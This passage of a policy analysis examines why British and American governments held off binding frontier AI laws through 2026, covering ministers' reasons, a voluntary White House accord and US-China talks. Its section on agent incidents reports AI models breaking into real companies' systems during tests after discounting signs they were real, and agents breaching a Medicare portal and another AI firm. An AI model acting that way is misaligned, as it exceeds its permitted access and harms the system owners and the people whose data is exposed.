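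Ministers came closer to making the claim about present safeguards. On 29 January Baroness Lloyd said that the institute had tested more than 30 models, that companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". She was replying to a call for a moratorium, which would be a binding limit, but she may not have meant that voluntary testing was also better than a modest testing law. She also said she could not speculate about future legislation.

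Lord Leong told peers five days later that the institute had carried out more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". Another reply, after the King's Speech, put the total at over 30 models in about two and a half years, which suggests that he was mistaken about the period. These figures don't include how many models had serious faults or how often a company released one anyway.

The January minister also made the immature-science claim, and more openly. Pressed on the "free pass" for developers, he said the government was trying "to find out what is best before we come up with a solution" on regulation, and he wanted evidence from academics and companies first. This resembles Sunak's position in 2023, but it is harder to defend after more than two years of testing by a specialist state body. If ministers still could not decide whether companies should have to share their models with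 testers, they could have said what they needed to learn.

Supporters of regulation also treated the institute's expertise as a reason for Parliament to act. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate on 29 January, quoted the institute's warning that unintended behaviour could, in a worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief). Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed a bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, so that a future government could not close it overnight.

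The House of Commons committee that oversees the business department reached a similar view. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about its safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a deployment. It also used growth as an argument for regulation, estimating that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but only if people trust the technology enough to use it.

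### Pressure for a law in late 2026

ControlAI, which had briefed many of these politicians, says more than 110 of them have signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, and most signatories have no say over the government's timetable. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

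The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that the UK had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the power stations and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to lawyers, one of whom replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit but doesn't usually commit a crime. A larger gap in the argument is that a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, so neither copyright law nor a shortage of data centres protects the British public from it.

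In October Narayan made a different argument in a speech at Imperial College London. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but "we won't look to law alone". The comparison is a good argument for having experts in government but a weaker one for voluntary testing, because factory inspectors had an act of Parliament to enforce and the institute doesn't.

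On the same day, the government said it would consider stronger protections through an existing cybersecurity bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), these could cover serious AI incidents, near misses and the risk that autonomous systems escape human control. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment a week later, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic of the plan, read the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. If she is right, the government was using a cybersecurity bill to seek some of the powers it had promised in an AI bill.

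### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the plainest reason so far for not legislating on frontier AI, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. It also cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created.

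This differs from the competition argument in Washington and Paris, because Reynolds spoke for a country that depends on foreign suppliers and worries about annoying them. His position also reverses the earlier case for a law, which Kyle wanted in 2024 to secure the institute's access to models. Two years later, officials saw a law as a threat to that access. Voluntary testing can therefore hold back legislation even if the tests never show that a model is safe, because the testers need the companies' goodwill.

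There is little evidence for this fear, though it is plausible. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law to explain its 7%, and the figure for the EU, which had one, was only four percentage points higher. However, Britain is a smaller market, and companies might be more willing to leave it than to leave the EU. Access can also disappear for other reasons, as when American export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

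### Delay without a vote

Between 2023 and 2026 ministers said they were waiting because of innovation, limited understanding, copyright, the point-of-use approach and access to American models. The reasons changed, as did the governing party and then the prime minister, but the UK still had no law on frontier models. Several causes may have contributed to the delay. Alternatively, one unstated cause, such as relations with Washington, may have mattered throughout, and ministers may have given whichever public reason was most convenient at the time.

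British ministers can stop their own bill by leaving it out of the King's Speech, without publishing a draft or giving a reason. In the US, by contrast, Senator Rand Paul had to object aloud to stop the AI Emergency Button Act, and Governor Newsom had to explain his veto in writing. The lack of a UK law is therefore weak evidence for any single explanation. The unpublished drafts of Kyle's bill, and the advice officials gave when ministers postponed it, would be much better evidence of why ministers waited than anything said in the Lords.

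## Whether policy moved when events weakened one of the arguments

British ministers never had to defend their delay in a vote, so it is hard to tell which of their reasons mattered. In the United States, several events in 2025 and 2026 made one argument against regulation less believable, and politicians had to respond in public.

If legislators delay regulation because they trust promises of technical safety, a visible safety failure should make regulation more likely by removing their reason to wait. If they delay because of rivalry with China, their resistance should harden when the American lead narrows and soften when the two governments start to talk. The predictions in the table are inferences from this reasoning.

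| Event | If technical assurances hold rules back | If rivalry with China holds rules back | What followed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 narrows the US lead, January 2025 | No change | Resistance hardens | More talk of a race, but the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws and two states passed safety laws |
| Claude Mythos Preview shows strong hacking skills, spring 2026 | Support for rules grows | Unclear, since an American company is ahead but the stakes are higher | The administration planned voluntary reviews of new models |
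| Trump postpones an order on those reviews, then signs it, May–June 2026 | No change within 12 days | He doesn't sign unless the order changes | He signed a version with a shorter review period |
| Companies disclose that AI agents broke into outside systems, July–October 2026 | Support for rules grows | No change | New bills and some Republican concern, but no federal law |
| Heads of AI companies ask for oversight, September 2026 | Support for rules grows | No change | A voluntary accord |
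| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | No change | Resistance softens | No visible change by early December |

### DeepSeek and the narrower lead

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, and anyone could download it. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call.

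Trump had already begun to deregulate by then. He took office on the day R1 came out and immediately revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to test their models and share the results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement that effectively ended those requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised the repeal, so DeepSeek can't have caused it.

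Officials' later statements fit the prediction better. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". But he also argued for growth and alleged regulatory capture, warning against killing a young industry and suggesting that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush competitors. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished in June 2026, attributes the administration's greater emphasis on competition to advances by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms.

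The narrower US lead over China after DeepSeek released R1 seems to have made the competition argument more common but not decisive. Five months after the release, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. That autumn, California's governor signed SB 53, even though business groups had cited DeepSeek in arguing against it.

### Mythos and the order Trump signed at the second attempt

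In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model so good at exploiting flaws in software that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. By May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, an idea they had mocked when Biden's officials proposed it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration had renamed a year earlier to remove the word "safety", reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models.

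Platformer attributes the change to Mythos. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the sequence of events is hard to explain otherwise. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* also describes months of reported debate in the administration over the security dangers of advanced models. David Sacks's recent move from AI czar to an advisory council may also have contributed to the change, since he had been the leading opponent of regulation in the White House.

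Mythos is an imperfect test of the claim about present safeguards, because the model had not escaped anyone's control. It made AI look more dangerous, but Anthropic had voluntarily limited its release, which someone could cite as proof that companies behave responsibly. It also gave people worried about China a reason to want oversight, since a rival could soon build a similar model and use it against American infrastructure.

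Trump was due to sign the resulting executive order on 21 May in front of a group of chief executives, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues reported that he did not specify which parts of the order he disliked, and that it would have created only a voluntary framework.

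Other explanations came out the same day. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. One source said the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Another said it was unclear why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, or whether a company that had shared a model with the government for up to 90 days could meanwhile let allied countries test it.

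Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the two texts. The government would get a model up to 30 days, rather than 90, before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, and officials would consult the commerce secretary instead of going straight to the head of the standards institute. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the signed order "practically the same document" and a minor win for the industry.

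The American lead over China can't have changed much in 12 days. If Trump had postponed the order because any such scheme would endanger the lead, he should have refused to sign it in June too. The competition argument could still explain the shorter review, because 90 days is a long time when the best Chinese models are only months behind. But some in the industry had asked for 14 days, so the cut from 90 to 30 days moved the text about four-fifths of the way to their position, which suggests company pressure at least as much. Neither argument explains why the scheme needed to change when any developer could decline to take part. Cooksey attributes the change to companies' fear that a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

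The signed order shows how much concern about Mythos had changed the administration's position. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called it a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but noted that the order expressly rejects any intention to require licences or prior approval. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

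### Agents that broke into real systems

The disclosures that began in July are a better test, because they involved failures of the developers' own safeguards. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that an OpenAI system had hacked into another AI company on its own and that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

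Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune.

These events weakened the claim that existing protections suffice, and they should have moved anyone who sincerely relied on it. They did help bring binding rules into discussion. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, and that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. That bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Hawley argued for it partly by saying that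 the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to formalize it.

But the incidents alone did not change the focus of Washington's debate about AI. Until the weekend of 12 September, six weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, the debate was still largely about data centres and electricity bills. Congress had been away for five of those weeks, which may fully explain the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject with a public warning that called on the leading companies to slow down.

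### The reasons leaders gave in September

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk also asked for more government oversight, and NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic supported letting independent watchdogs assess how companies develop their models. Congress did not act, despite this unusual support from several of the largest developers.

The table draws on three accounts from 14 and 15 September: *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

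| Leader | Reason given | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | The alarm is a "hoax", the government already has power over these companies, and "Whoever wins AI wins" | Denial of the danger; existing law; competition |
| Mike Johnson, Republican speaker of the House | Companies can police themselves, Congress is not the expert, and a moratorium would cost the US its edge over China | Present safeguards; close to immature science; competition |
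| John Thune, Republican leader in the Senate | Guardrails make sense for frontier models, but with a light touch, because the US is in a race with China | Qualified support; competition |
| John Barrasso, Thune's deputy | No proposal is ready for a vote, and time is short | Calendar |
| Thom Tillis, Republican senator | Companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then put some of it into law | Industry first, law later |
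| Hakeem Jeffries, Democratic leader in the House | Congress should act at once to slow development down | For regulation |
| Maria Cantwell, senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee | Federal rules must be strong and include independent testing, or they should not override state laws | For stricter regulation |

None of them predicted that researchers would soon solve alignment. Tillis came closest when he asked for a "Manhattan Project", but he wanted companies to use it to design a system of self-regulation. Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", meaning a legislative one, and he warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand.

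The competition argument was prominent, but Johnson used it against a moratorium, which was easy to argue against. He said a moratorium would give China the advantage. Some progressives did want one, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development. The bills most likely to pass were much less restrictive. Thune's bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require companies to report serious risks and plan how to deal with them, which is unlikely to let China overtake the United States.

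Johnson also continued to point to present safeguards after the summer's failures, saying that there were "existing guardrails" and that companies shared the responsibility. Sacks said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without a law if they thought development was moving too fast. His argument leaves out the reason companies gave for wanting a law, which was that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

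Some Republicans did shift. Thune told Axios that "the threats are real" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. Politicians rarely say openly that an argument changed their minds, but Rogers may have had electoral reasons to do so, since he was running in a swing state when voters were uneasy about AI.

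### Why the companies' request did not produce a law

Industry opposition can't explain this inaction by itself, because companies had also failed in June to get a bill they wanted. A day after Trump signed his order, they stepped up their lobbying for federal relief from state AI laws, though probably too late, according to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The September requests for regulation don't prove that every company would have supported a strict bill, since a company risks little by asking for regulation if it expects no law to pass.

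The industry was divided too. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Trump's allies among venture capitalists saw the alarm as a ploy by dominant firms to secure favourable rules. This division gave legislators who opposed a bill experts and executives to quote, but it doesn't explain why the narrower measures failed, such as the independent assessment that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Musk, who was among the executives who spoke to Trump before the postponement in May, had changed his position by September and was asking for oversight, but Trump's position stayed the same.

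The election calendar was a real obstacle. Thune's first day back was 14 September, the House planned to leave at the end of that week, and the Senate had until about the end of the month. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as "essentially shut". Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January, which would strengthen their bargaining position.

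Yet time can't have been the only problem, because congressional leaders could have made time for a safety bill if they had wanted one. The House scheduled a vote that week on protecting households from the cost of data centres' electricity. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) later described a measure on those costs as relatively toothless, and as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm. If the calendar was the main obstacle, a bill much like Thune's should advance soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

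The Obernolte–Trahan bill's three-year preemption of state laws also divided potential supporters, putting off some safety advocates and some Democrats. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found the party split between compromise and sweeping rules, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft. But Thune named two main Democratic objections to his own bill, and both concerned federal rules rather than preemption. Democrats wanted testing before release to be compulsory, while his bill let companies opt in. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write rules, which Thune feared would give the executive too much power. The dispute was therefore largely about how strict the federal rules should be. It also began before the companies' warnings, since *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026)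 reported on 11 September that Cantwell had raised her concerns two days earlier.

Trump's opposition probably mattered most among Republicans. If all 100 senators vote, overriding a veto takes 67. With 47 seats, as in 2025, Democrats and their allies would need 20 Republicans to override a veto, but only 13 to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. A Republican who doubted that enough colleagues would defy the president had little reason to defy him first. ABC News reported that Johnson had largely deferred to the White House, and Senator Kennedy's remark that his caucus had no appetite for regulating AI fits the same pattern. Thune, however, told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in". He believed that Trump was partly pushing back against paranoia about the subject, and that Trump preferred to have companies, rather than Congress or the administration, find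 ways to secure their systems. If Thune was right, Trump might still have signed a mild bill, which makes the disagreement between Thune and Cantwell more important.

The president may hold his position because of the competition argument, so his position doesn't replace that argument as an explanation. But he used the argument in a way that no change in the race could affect. When DeepSeek narrowed the lead, he treated it as a reason to hurry. When he said in September 2026 that the US was "leading by a lot", he treated that as a reason not to stifle AI. A large lead should leave some room for caution. Someone who thinks any lead is worth protecting could sincerely hold both views, but then the size of the lead wouldn't affect his decisions.

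### A voluntary accord

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the main AI companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

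Under the accord's first deadlines, companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should check. Opponents of SB 1047 had called missing standards a reason not to legislate. The gap was evidently acceptable in a voluntary scheme, perhaps because nobody can fine a company for failing to meet standards that have not been set.

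The six companies include Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had played down the danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose heads had warned about it. The accord's terms were about as demanding as all six could accept. Visible failures thus did lead to a response, but it was a more formal version of the safeguards that had just failed.

Yew and Judge's theory suggests that voluntary schemes like this reduce pressure on a legislature. The timing only weakly supports that idea. Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled early on the same morning, before the lunch, so the accord itself did not stall them. The prospect of an accord could have stalled them, since Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders.

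### Talks with China

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold formal discussions on AI. He postponed his own order the same month to protect the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was helping to lead both AI policy and economic relations with China, saw no contradiction. He said in June that China was willing to talk only because the US was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". On this view, talks are a reason to keep racing, and the prediction that they would soften resistance is wrong.

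Before the September summit with Xi Jinping, Cantwell and 16 other senators instead asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on testing, monitoring and human control, with technical means of checking that both sides complied. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter, which cites recent safety incidents as evidence that unregulated testing and release threaten infrastructure at home and abroad.

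They got part of what they wanted. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government included it in a written statement.

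No Republican leader appears to have cited the talks as a reason to reconsider a bill. Days after the September summit, Trump again promised never to stifle the technology. The House was away for most of the time between the two meetings, so its members had few chances to show they had changed their minds. The talks may matter more if they reach the details the senators asked for. A government that promises another country that it will control its own AI models needs some power over the companies that build them, and a voluntary accord gives it very little.

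### Causes that arrived together

These events came too close together to measure their separate effects. Between 30 July and 29 September, companies disclosed break-ins, their leaders asked for regulation, Congress returned from a break, an election approached and Trump met Xi. Most of these events also changed several beliefs at once. Mythos made AI look more dangerous and confirmed that an American company was ahead. The break-ins weakened trust in company safeguards but also made those companies' warnings easier to believe.

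A few months is also a short time to pass a law. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and California took a year to replace a vetoed bill with a milder one. So the lack of a federal law 12 weeks after Amodei's warning is weak evidence that the warning failed.

Researchers could learn more from what individual members said than from whether a bill passed. They could use public statements from before July to identify two groups, members who had opposed rules because they trusted company safeguards and members who had opposed them because of China. If trust in safeguards was a real reason, the break-ins should have moved the first group more:

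effect = (change in support among the first group) − (change in support among the second)

Suppose support for compulsory testing rose by 15 percentage points in the first group and by 8 in the second. The election and the general alarm would have affected both groups, so subtracting the smaller rise from the larger removes most of their influence and leaves 7 points. This method works only if support would otherwise have changed by about the same amount in both groups, and if enough members clearly belong to one group or the other. Johnson, who used both arguments at a single press conference, would fit in neither.
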